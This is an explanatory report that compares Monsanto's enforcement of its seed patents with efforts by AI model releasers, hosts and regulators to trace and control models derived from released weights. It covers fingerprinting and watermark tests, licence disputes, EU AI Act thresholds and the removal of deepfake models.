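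### Watermarks that pass to a student

A company that sells access to a model can mark the text it generates instead. Watermarking software uses a secret key to influence the choice between plausible next tokens, which creates a pattern that readers don't notice. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a student model trained on watermarked text can pick up traces of the pattern, and they called such text "radioactive".

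Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026) developed a more sensitive test in *Watermark Basins*. They calculate how training on the suspect model's answers would change a small reference model. They do the same for text that the teacher model generates with its real watermark key and with 999 decoy keys, and remove the changes that text from unwatermarked models also causes. If the real key produces the change closest to the suspect's out of all 1,000 keys, the p-value is 1/1,000.

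One experiment used a watermarked DeepSeek model to teach mathematics to 1,200 student models for each watermark setting. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the student models with the easiest setting and 45% with the hardest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the 2024 method.

The new test did no better than chance when watermarked text made up a tenth or less of the training examples. It also did poorly when student models were further fine-tuned on unmarked reasoning text. After this fine-tuning, with the easiest watermark setting and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected only 3% of student models, while the 2024 method still detected 39%.

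*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) also marks the teacher's outputs and reports better results than an older watermark. It measured error rates on 100 marked and 100 unmarked simulations, too few to measure a false-alarm rate far below 1%.

Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. These watermarks can't show whether Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 came out in July.

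Watermarking software, like antidistillation sampling, is of little use once the weights are public. A releaser could train the watermark into the model itself, but Zhu and colleagues note that such a watermark holds up poorly under further fine-tuning.

The table compares how well the tests cope with different changes to a model.

| Test | Further fine-tuning | Merging | Compression | Distillation |
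|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Usually works, even after very long training | Works if the investigator has the right possible parents | Bin Adil and Aamir matched a 4-bit copy to its parent almost perfectly, but their tool could not fully read some formats | Does not work |
| Comparing answers | Nikolić and colleagues found 80–90% of derivatives | No separate figure | No separate figure | Needs a different method and suitable control models |
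| Planted fingerprint | Depends on the design | *KinGuard* kept nearly all its marks, but two older designs quickly lost theirs | *Prompt2Fingerprint* still worked | Probably fails, because distillers are unlikely to use the secret prompts |
| Watermarked text | Often fails | Not tested by Chang and colleagues | Works at 8 bits, with mixed results at 4 | Works for many students if most of their training text is watermarked |

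### Why a match found by searching needs more evidence

Suppose a releaser scans 2 million models, slightly more than Laufer and colleagues mapped, using a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If nearly all the models are unrelated to its own, it should expect about 200 false alarms:

2,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 200

If there are also 50 undeclared derivatives and the test finds them all, the releaser has 250 matches, and only one in five is genuine.

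The same test is much more convincing if there was already a reason for suspicion. Suppose a former employee says that a company copied the model, and the releaser thinks this is as likely to be true as false. The odds after a match are:

odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate) = 1 × (1 ÷ 0.0001) = 10,000 to 1

A releaser could search with a quick test, then check the matches with the exact weight test, using a much stricter cut-off. At a false-alarm rate of one in a billion, a scan of all 2 million models should produce about 0.002 false alarms. A watermark test with 1,000 keys cannot be that strict, and would wrongly flag about 2,000 models in the same scan. Combining two weaker tests helps only if they make different mistakes. Two tests that both compare answers, for example, might both wrongly flag models trained on similar data.

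### The Pangu dispute

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention matrices, which determine how a model relates different tokens. This gave four curves per model, and they measured how closely the curves of different models correlated. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

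Yoon and colleagues also showed that known derivatives had curves much like their parents'. One was a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made from an ordinary Qwen model, and the researchers suspected Huawei of doing the same. As further evidence, zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published code contained a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team.

Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Its laboratory said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Huawei also said it had trained the model from scratch on its own chips and had properly licensed and marked the open-source code it used, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

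The correlation is a good reason to investigate but weak proof. The comparison reduces the millions of weights in each matrix to one number, so models with similar designs and training methods might produce similar curves. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9, and twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated ones would reach 0.927. The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused Alibaba's code, which is different from reusing its weights.

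HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could rerun it during the dispute. A closer comparison of the weights would have been more persuasive. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a method that gives p-values even for models with different sizes and tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens).

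### What a claimant needs besides descent

Even conclusive proof that Pangu came from Qwen might not have given Alibaba much of a legal claim. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, so it would have had to show that Huawei broke a condition of the license, for example by leaving out a required notice. It would also have needed an enforceable right in the weights, and whether it had one is doubtful.

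After a positive test, the main question left for Monsanto was usually whether the farmer had permission to grow the crop. A releaser that proves descent must still show that the law or a contract gives it some control over the derivative. Proof of distillation is even less useful by itself, because it does not show fraud or a broken contract.

Evidence of descent can be useful even without a lawsuit, because a company may prefer to give credit rather than keep denying where its model came from. Public attention to a model's origins mattered in the 2026 cases involving the software company Cursor and the Japanese company Rakuten.

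## The record of enforcement

Monsanto had patents, signed contracts and a test that cost a few dollars, but it still needed a large staff to stop farmers from replanting its soybeans. *Seed Giants vs. U.S. Farmers* (Barker, Freese and Kimbrell, 2013) reports that in 2003 the company had a department of 75 people and a budget of $10 million for pursuing farmers for patent infringement. The report was written for the Center for Food Safety, the campaign group that supported Bowman. Disputes over released models have been fewer and have rarely gone beyond a letter or a public complaint.

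### From a phone call to a settlement

Monsanto's investigations often began with a tip from a neighbour. The company ran a free telephone line for anonymous tips, and the employee in charge said she got about two calls a day (St. Louis Beacon, *Anonymous tipsters often prompt Monsanto farm investigations*, 2013). Staff then checked whether the farmer had bought enough seed for the acreage. If the company opened an investigation, it sent the details to a private firm in St. Louis, whose investigators went to the farm and asked about saved seed.

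Monsanto says about half the farmers admitted it readily and many others did so later. The company then negotiated a payment. CropLife's *Monsanto*, which sets out the company's case, says many of these farmers remained customers.

Bowman refused to settle. He told the Beacon that the agents who visited him were polite, but for six to nine months afterwards Monsanto wrote to him, proposing settlements and threatening to sue. His late crops eventually cost him $84,456 in damages.

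Other farmers gave Barker and colleagues harsher accounts. Some said investigators had trespassed or pretended to be conducting surveys. An Illinois couple found that someone had forged the husband's signature on their agreement, writing "Tony" where he always signed "Anthony". They ran out of money and settled anyway. David Runyon, an Indiana farmer, bought unpatented soybeans from universities, but Monsanto treated his purchases of glyphosate as evidence against him. It eventually dropped the investigation, which had already cost him a good deal. These accounts come from the farmers and from a group that campaigned against Monsanto. Still, buying glyphosate is weak evidence of replanting, because it has other uses on a farm.

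Monsanto also sued businesses that seed savers relied on. A farmer who wants to replant usually hires a seed cleaner to remove chaff and weed seeds from the harvest. Monsanto sued one seed cleaner, Maurice Parr, for encouraging his customers to infringe its patents. Parr spent more than $25,000 on lawyers before appearing in court, then settled. He says he lost almost 90% of his customers. Monsanto used his records to identify eleven of them, who also settled. Its case against a grain cooperative in Pilot Grove, Missouri, led to settlements with 25 farmers and lawsuits against two more.

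### How many farmers Monsanto sued

Monsanto and its critics published similar totals for lawsuits. The Center for Food Safety's *Monsanto Assault on US Farmers Detailed in New Report* uses the earliest count in the table.

| Count | Suits | Defendants | Full trials | Recorded judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners, January 2005 | 90 | 147 farmers, 39 businesses | No figure | $15.3 million |
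| Campaigners, December 2012 | 142 | 410 farmers, 56 businesses | No figure | 72, worth $23.7 million |
| Campaigners, January 2013 | 144 | 410 farmers, 56 businesses | No figure | 72, worth $23.7 million |
| Monsanto, about 2010 | 145 since 1997 | No figure | 9, all won by Monsanto | No figure |

Monsanto's total was already 145 in about 2010, when it reported an average of 11 suits a year over 13 years, probably because it could count from its own files while the campaigners searched public court records. But the Beacon found Monsanto giving the same total for 15 years of enforcement, so the company may have stopped updating it. The two counts differ by only one to three suits, which hardly matters here.

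More than 275,000 farmers a year bought seed under Monsanto's agreements, and the company sued about one in 25,000 of them each year. Barker and colleagues cite reports that it investigated roughly 500 a year, or about one in 550.

The figures for settlements are much less certain. Monsanto said it had settled almost 700 matters out of court. In 2006 the Center for Food Safety used documents from the company's website to estimate that there had been 2,391 to 4,531 "seed piracy matters" in 19 states, and that farmers had paid $85.7 million to $160.6 million. Monsanto later removed the documents. Some of the matters in the Center's estimate may have ended without payment, so its total may not be comparable with Monsanto's count of settlements.

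No-Till Farmer's *Monsanto Suing Growers* quotes Monsanto as putting its average settlement at $99,200. At that average, 700 settlements would total about $69 million, nearly three times the recorded judgments. Monsanto said it donated the proceeds to youth programmes, but the only donations the Beacon lists are $900,000 in scholarships over seven years.

Recorded judgments averaged about $329,000 and ranged from $5,595 to just over $3 million. These figures can leave out the costs a losing farmer paid. In *Monsanto v. Thomason*, the damages owed to Monsanto and the cotton seed company Delta and Pine Land came to $670,545, and legal fees, field tests and other expenses added $500,839.

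If the department's budget stayed at $10 million a year, 15 years of enforcement would have cost $150 million, far more than the judgments brought in. Settlements may have covered much of the difference. The main return was probably seed sales to farmers who kept buying because they knew the company might check.

### The price of McFarling's saved seed

Homan McFarling, a Mississippi farmer, bought tolerant soybeans in 1998 and signed Monsanto's agreement. He replanted part of his harvest in 1999 and again in 2000. Monsanto sued for breach of contract and patent infringement, and the case reached the federal appeals court for patents three times.

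The contract set damages in advance at 120 times the licence fee. On the second appeal, the court agreed that McFarling had broken the contract but struck down this clause as a penalty. Monsanto then dropped its contract claim, relied on a single patent, and won damages of about $375,000 and a permanent ban on further unauthorised use.

The last appeal, *Monsanto Company v. Homan McFarling* (2007), went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit and concerned how much McFarling owed for each bag of seed. McFarling argued for $6.50, the licence fee Monsanto charged. Monsanto's expert put the figure at more than $73, and the jury chose $40. McFarling's lawyer, Mark Lemley, later co-wrote the main study of AI licence terms.

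The court upheld the jury's figure. Farmers who obeyed the agreement paid the $6.50 fee and also bought new seed for $19 to $22 a bag, so charging McFarling only the fee would have left him better off than they were. The figure could exceed even $28.50, the most those farmers paid for the fee and a bag of seed together, because yearly purchases also helped Monsanto monitor seed quality and recruit seed companies. On a cautious reading of the evidence, a bag of tolerant seed was worth $31 to $61 more to a farmer than ordinary seed, because it raised yields and made weed control cheaper. A farmer might therefore have agreed to pay $40.

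A releaser would have trouble repeating this. If a court struck down the damages clause in a model licence, the releaser would probably have no patent to rely on instead. And if the model is free, there is no licence fee or purchase price on which to base a reasonable payment.

### Seed that arrived on the wind

Percy Schmeiser, who grew canola in Saskatchewan, never signed Monsanto's agreement. In 1997 he sprayed some of his plants with glyphosate, and most of them survived. He saved seed from that part of the field and planted about 1,000 acres with it in 1998. Monsanto sued. Schmeiser said that pollen had blown the resistance gene into his crop and that he did not want it.

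Canada's Supreme Court ruled against Schmeiser by 5 to 4 in May 2004. The majority held that Monsanto's patent on genes and cells gave the company rights over activities involving the whole plant, according to *Supreme Court Rules on Schmeiser v Monsanto* (2004) in the CBA's National Intellectual Property Section Newsletter. Schmeiser had saved and planted seed that he knew, or ought to have known, was herbicide-tolerant, regardless of how the gene had first arrived.

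But Schmeiser owed Monsanto nothing, because the company had asked for his profits from the invention and he had made none. He did not spray the 1998 crop with glyphosate, and he sold it at the ordinary price. The Supreme Court of Canada cancelled the trial judge's award of C$19,832 and left each side to pay its own costs. Dan Charles, reporting for NPR, called the victory a public relations disaster for Monsanto.

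Canadian courts did award money when the patented trait had earned the farmer a profit. In a later case in the Federal Courts Reports, a farmer had to hand over C$40,137.94 in profits from his 2004 soybean crop.

Organic farmers in the United States worried that they could infringe seed patents without doing anything. The Center for Food Safety said in 2005 that farmers were being sued after pollen or stray seed contaminated their fields. In 2011 the Organic Seed Growers and Trade Association (OSGATA) and others asked a federal court to declare that Monsanto could not enforce its patents against them. They cited the company's 144 lawsuits and 700 settlements, and its refusal to promise in writing not to sue them.

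The Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto wrongly sued farmers for patent infringement?* reports that OSGATA could not produce evidence in court that Monsanto sued over accidental contamination. Monsanto had said publicly, in a statement that Hoosier Ag Today reprinted, that it would not enforce its patents over trace amounts that got into a field by accident. In 2013 the appeals court held Monsanto to that assurance and dismissed the case because the growers no longer had a real dispute with the company.

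The assurance is binding under judicial estoppel, which bars a party that wins a case on one position from later taking the opposite one. The court took a trace to mean about 1%. The OSU Farm Office explains that Monsanto could still sue a grower who unknowingly used or sold seed with more than that. The court did not decide whether the patents were valid.

### Collecting where farmers sell their grain

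Monsanto had little hope of suing farmers individually in southern Brazil. By the early 2000s, most soybean growers in Rio Grande do Sul were planting herbicide-tolerant seed smuggled from Argentina. Monsanto had not sold them the seed, so it had no contracts with them and no customer list.

Monsanto made agreements with grain traders and cooperatives. A farmer who delivered soybeans had to declare whether they were herbicide-tolerant, and if they were, the buyer deducted a fee for Monsanto. The buyer tested loads declared as ordinary and charged more if the test was positive. Farmers who had bought certified seed had already paid, so they could deliver a corresponding amount without a deduction. The fee for saved seed was eventually about 2% of the crop's value.

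Nearly everyone who grew soybeans had to sell them to a fairly small number of buyers, who already tested grain and kept accounts. This system therefore did not depend on finding the right fields or negotiating with each farmer.

Farmers' unions challenged the fee in 2009, arguing that Brazil's law on plant varieties let them replant and sell their harvest. A state judge agreed in 2012, but a higher state court reversed the decision, and in 2019 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice ruled for Monsanto. By then the company had stopped collecting the fee for its first soybean trait, after a separate dispute over when the patent expired.

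Argentina had a similar crop and export trade, but Monsanto had no patent there on the original gene, and the seed law let farmers replant. Many farmers also bought seed from unlicensed sellers. Monsanto stopped selling soybean seed there in 2004, then tried to get exporters to collect a fee. When that failed, it sued European importers and lost in *Cefetra*.

Monsanto tried again with a newer trait, Intacta, and had exporters test grain for it. In 2016 the Argentine government began requiring its approval for such tests. The two sides reached a compromise, but many farmers still used the trait without paying, and Bayer, by then Monsanto's owner, announced in 2021 that it would give up the business. Although the tests worked and the exporters were easy to find, Monsanto failed, mainly because it lacked a clear right at the start and enough government support later.

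### Four disputes over released weights

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no AI developer had sued for damages or a court order to enforce its model terms. It is uncertain whether that is still true for released weights in December 2026, but the releaser is not known to have sued in any of the following four disputes.

Meta limited its first Llama model to approved researchers and non-commercial use. In early March 2023, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta responded with takedown requests.

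Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asked GitHub to remove a project that helped people download Meta's model weights. Meta said in the notice that most of other users' copies of the project infringed too, so GitHub applied it to all 403 projects in the network. Meta did not have to prove that copyright protects weights. US law shields a host from damages if it removes material promptly after a notice, and the copyright owner usually has to sue only if whoever posted the material files an objection.

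The notice worked on GitHub but could not remove private copies or files that people shared directly with each other. In June two US senators wrote that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The next month Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses.

Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used a Llama model to build a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. The researchers had described the tool in a paper published that June.

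Meta told Reuters that any use of Llama by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but an American court order would probably have had no effect on a military institute in Beijing. A few days later, Meta announced that it was changing its rules to let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's licence for its K2 models requires large companies to display the Kimi name. The requirement probably applied to Cursor, which had reported more than $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025.

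Accounts differ on who discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees who examined the model. Cursor then confirmed the connection and said that about a quarter of the training behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base.

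Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that Cursor had used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor may therefore have had separate terms and broken no licence. Moonshot still got public credit without having to prove in court that it had any rights in the weights.

Moonshot's next licence, for Kimi K3, was stricter. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months (quoted in Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The K2 threshold was $20 million per month.

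**Rakuten and DeepSeek.** On 17 March 2026 Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 under Apache 2.0, calling it Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten 2026). The company had developed it in a government-backed programme. Within a day, according to the technology site KOCPC, developers noticed that its configuration file named DeepSeek V3 as the model type and listed dimensions that matched DeepSeek V3's.

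A configuration file describes a model's design, so the match did not by itself prove that Rakuten had used DeepSeek's weights. The licence dispute was simpler, because the MIT licence requires little more than keeping its notices. KOCPC reports that Rakuten deleted the MIT licence and added a file called NOTICE, which drew accusations of licence laundering.

DeepSeek has taken no known action. A separate notice file can satisfy the MIT licence if it reproduces the required text, so Rakuten could fix the problem by adding one, without retraining the model, withdrawing it or paying anyone.

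### Why seed companies sued more often

Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the lack of lawsuits, since many AI developers can afford lawyers. They think the weak legal case is a more likely reason. Winning could also hurt a developer, because websites could use a ruling that enforced its terms on copying to stop it from collecting training data. If it lost, the decision could weaken everyone's terms, including those Meta relies on to protect data on its social networks.

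The table compares the conditions that helped or hindered enforcement.

| Condition | US soybeans | Brazilian soybeans | Argentine soybeans | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear legal right | Patent, usually with a signed contract | Patent, though farmers challenged the fee | No patent on the original gene | Doubtful copyright; a contract only with people who accepted the terms |
| Revenue worth suing for | Fee and seed price every year | Share of the harvest's value | Large in principle, but hard to collect | Usually none, except from large companies |
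| Identifiable users | Customer lists and visible fields | Farmers who deliver grain | A few large exporters | Companies and publishers, but not most private users |
| Point of collection | Seed dealer | Grain buyer | Exporter, with opposition from the government | Some hosts and cloud services |
| Cheap test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, if the weights are available to compare |

Tests for detecting derived models have improved quickly, but Argentina shows that a test achieves little without a right to payment. Schmeiser's case shows that even a proven infringement may bring the patent holder no money if the infringer made none from it. Both problems are common with free models.

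Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are the closest to the Brazilian system. The model's files take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for most people's computers, so nearly everyone has to use it through a company with suitable machines. These companies are identifiable and have customers and revenue. Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's price. The matching prices may reflect agreements with Moonshot or ordinary competition.

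This would not work as well for a model small enough to run on a laptop. Someone who has downloaded such a model can use it without going through a buyer or a host, whereas a soybean farmer has to sell the crop.

### Whether publicity can replace lawsuits

The Cursor and Rakuten disputes can also be read as successes for enforcement. Developers found the connections within days, and Cursor confirmed its use of Kimi without a court order. Monsanto needed a tip line and paid investigators, but people who enjoy examining new models do similar work for free. If a releaser mainly wants credit, a quick public correction may be better than years of litigation over whether copyright protects weights.

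Private threats can also help companies enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley say they have seen AI companies make such threats, and a business may give in to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win. Monsanto's settlements worked partly the same way, although the company had a much stronger legal case.

But Cursor and Rakuten are well-known companies with prominent products. Most applications that drop a model's notices attract no attention, and publicity has evidently not produced general compliance, since so few applications keep the notices. Adding a name to a product page is also easy, and a company might resist much longer if the releaser wanted a share of its revenue.

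Publicity is even less likely to stop someone who means to do harm. Cursor had customers to reassure and a relationship with Moonshot to protect. The Chinese military researchers described their use of Llama in a published paper, so exposure was no threat to them, and they already had the weights. Someone using a model for fraud would probably hide it and would gain nothing by crediting the releaser.

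Strict terms may deter good-faith researchers more than criminals. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, which forbids users from removing safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. A university researcher who wants to test those measures may obey the rule or ask a lawyer first, while someone who wants to remove them to commit a crime has little reason to do either.

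Authorities do not need the licence to act against someone who misuses a modified model. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The suit sought penalties and a court order under California's unfair competition law, so the city did not have to show that anyone owned the weights or had accepted the developer's terms.

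## Giving duties to modifiers, hosts and states

A government can give duties to people who never accepted a releaser's terms. US regulators ended up relying on this power with StarLink, an insect-resistant maize. The Environmental Protection Agency approved it in 1998 for animal feed but not for human food, because its added protein might cause allergies. The company behind StarLink was responsible for getting growers to keep the harvest out of the food supply. In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies recalled about 300 products, although growers had planted it on less than 1% of US maize land.

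Agreements with growers had failed, so others had to clean up the contamination. The Department of Agriculture bought up contaminated seed, and mills and grain buyers tested deliveries for years. By 2008 regulators thought the testing was no longer worthwhile. The clean-up succeeded largely because maize growers buy new seed every year and most of the harvest passes through buyers who can test it. A downloaded model does not need to be replaced every year, and there is no similar point at which most copies can be tested. But modifiers, hosts and governments can still do some things that a releaser cannot.

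### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. A provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too.

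According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier takes on a provider's duties when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as many arithmetic operations as training the original model.

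Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and someone fine-tunes it with 10²¹:

10²¹ ÷ (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 0.00033, or about 0.03%

The modifier would need 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times as many, to reach the threshold. The table shows the results of the same test for some other modifications.

| Modification | Training, as a share of the original's | Over a third? |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tune in the example | 0.03% | No |
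| The biology training that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models | About 0.06% (305 million tokens against 550 billion) | No |
| A merge, or an edit that removes refusals without training | None | No |
| Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 | About 300%, if Cursor's figure refers to computing | Yes |

The rule would therefore apply to a large software company but to almost no harmful fine-tune.

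The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same amount of new data takes more computing in a larger model, so a fixed number would be harsher on people who modify large models. An earlier draft used a fixed number, about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*. That limit would have missed the fine-tune in the example too, as well as the adapters that people train to make fake images of a particular person. Training one for fifteen minutes on a home graphics card running at 100 trillion operations a second takes about 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a 30,000th of the draft limit.

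The European Commission accepts that few modifications meet the current threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. That is a sensible aim, since most fine-tunes are harmless and many of their makers are individuals or small companies. But the threshold depends on how much computing a modification uses, and removing a safeguard uses very little. Testing what a modified model can do would be a better guide to its danger, though testing hundreds of thousands of derivatives would be much more expensive.

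Lawyers have raised more practical objections. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that "significant change" is vague and that the threshold is hard to apply when only the original developer knows how much computing it used. If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk, a category that includes most models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

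The substitute can produce odd results. Someone who used 5 × 10²² operations to modify the model in the example would be far below the threshold if they knew how much computing the developer had used, but above it if they couldn't find out.

Since the one-third figure is only an indication, the Commission could decide that a small fine-tune had significantly changed a model, perhaps because it caused a very capable model to give help with weapons. It would then have to identify the modifier, who may be anonymous. The Act also covers only models that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist's model. And unless the original model had systemic risk, the modifier's duties would mostly be paperwork about the modification. The guidelines are not binding, although the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

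The original developer remains mostly responsible for smaller changes. The Commission requires a systemic risk assessment from anyone who makes a large modification, because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a change. This implies that the developer of a model with systemic risk should foresee smaller changes, such as the removal of refusals, and allow for them when testing the model before release.

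### What hosts can gate and delete

People who want to publish a derivative model need a host, much as farmers who replanted patented seed needed a seed cleaner. The host can refuse or delete the file whether or not whoever released the original model owns any rights in it.

A host can also control downloads. On Hugging Face, a releaser can require people to log in, share their contact details and accept the terms, and can approve each request individually. The European Commission's guidelines allow reasonable user checks of this kind without treating the model as less open. They also allow licences to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, but thresholds like Meta's and Moonshot's disqualify a model from the AI Act's open-source exemptions. Download checks cover only the host's copy, so one approved user can upload the file somewhere else, as happened with the first Llama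 model.

Most of the evidence on removal concerns image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times, and four fifths of the models were adapters. In a separate sample the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of the models made to depict real people targeted women. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes of training.

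Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people represented, and Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. But Civitai's rule applied to the images on the site, so an uploader could keep a model there by choosing innocent sample pictures. Hawkins and colleagues also found that a small group did much of the uploading, with one user posting 975 of the models. Banning the busiest accounts might therefore have achieved more than deleting files one at a time.

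In May 2025 Civitai banned all models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. A releaser's licence apparently played no part in the decision. A site that needs to take payments can resist its users more easily than it can resist its payment processors.

### Where the deleted models went

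Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and its users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The users gave the copies names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. A separate website let people look up a deleted model and follow a link to the new copy.

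Some of the activity may have moved to forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) finds a brief rise in the sharing of such tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggests that Civitai's ban may have caused it. The timing fits, but the rise came two months after the ban and could have other causes.

Two later studies measured how many deleted models were still available, with very different results.

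*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hosts for image models advertised for purposes that the hosts prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947, counting copies and versions separately. On one archive site, 997 of the 8,318 such models, or 12%, had disappeared from their original host. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) started from links that people shared on a 4chan board for making sexual images of real people. Nearly all the sexual models it found there came through a single archive, and 63% of the models shared through that archive had been deleted at their source at least once.

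The samples explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues included ordinary pornography and copyrighted cartoon characters, and only 935 of their models were for depicting real people. Cui and colleagues looked at what people intent on abuse were using, which is more relevant to whether removal stops them. They conclude hosts should focus on preventing publication, because deletion afterwards so often fails.

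Hosts could still make deletion work better. Wang and colleagues traced many of the archive's links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories holding them had no description or an empty one, so people browsing the site had little reason to report them. But a host can recognise a file without a description. Civitai identifies each model by a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the archivists use these hashes to find copies. Hosts could share the hashes of deleted models and block exact copies at upload. An uploader could get around this by changing a single weight, and the host would then need a lineage test.

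Searching for suspicious words works less well. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face with terms that it associates with abusive images, but those terms included "realistic" and "girl". The paper cautions that a matching word does not prove what a model is for.

None of these counts measures how many fewer images people made after Civitai's ban. The ban probably deterred casual users, since deleted models became harder to find and most of the 50,000 did not turn up in the count on Hugging Face. It did less to protect people who are not famous, because newer methods need only one photograph of the victim and no adapter made for that person. Such people made up 56% of the targets in the images and videos that Cui and colleagues collected in early 2026. Two thirds of the videos were made with Wan, Alibaba's general-purpose open-weight video model,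 which hosts are unlikely to delete.

### Companies that run models for others

A company that runs a model for its customers can refuse individual requests, so it has more control than a site that only distributes files. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should drop export controls and pay more attention to companies that provide access to models.

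Such companies do not always use that control. Wang and colleagues found that two companies that generate images on request offered 3,930 of the models in their study. Offering a model does not prove abuse, particularly as many of the models were for fictional characters, and a company can still filter the images it generates.

In an earlier case, the company OctoML generated the images that users requested on Civitai's website. OctoML's executives said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The two companies added safeguards after reporters began asking questions.

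Rules for such companies would cover most use of a model as large as Kimi K3, but much less use of image and video models. Cui and colleagues report that a popular image model needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and a version of the video model Wan needs 24, which some home computers have.

### Laws against the act or the tool

San Francisco's lawsuit against sexual deepfake websites had some effect. By mid-2025 the city reported that ten of the sites had shut down or become inaccessible in California, and that one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a court order. The outcome for the remaining operators is unclear. Some ran their sites from abroad, where a California court has little power over them.

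The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. It does not require anyone to remove the models used to make such images.

The UK has gone further and banned a type of model. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The bill has since become the Crime and Policing Act 2026. In May, Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026), a notice from a subscription site for online creators, cited the act as a source of the site's obligations. Parts of a UK act often take effect later than others, so the citation does not establish that the offence is in force.

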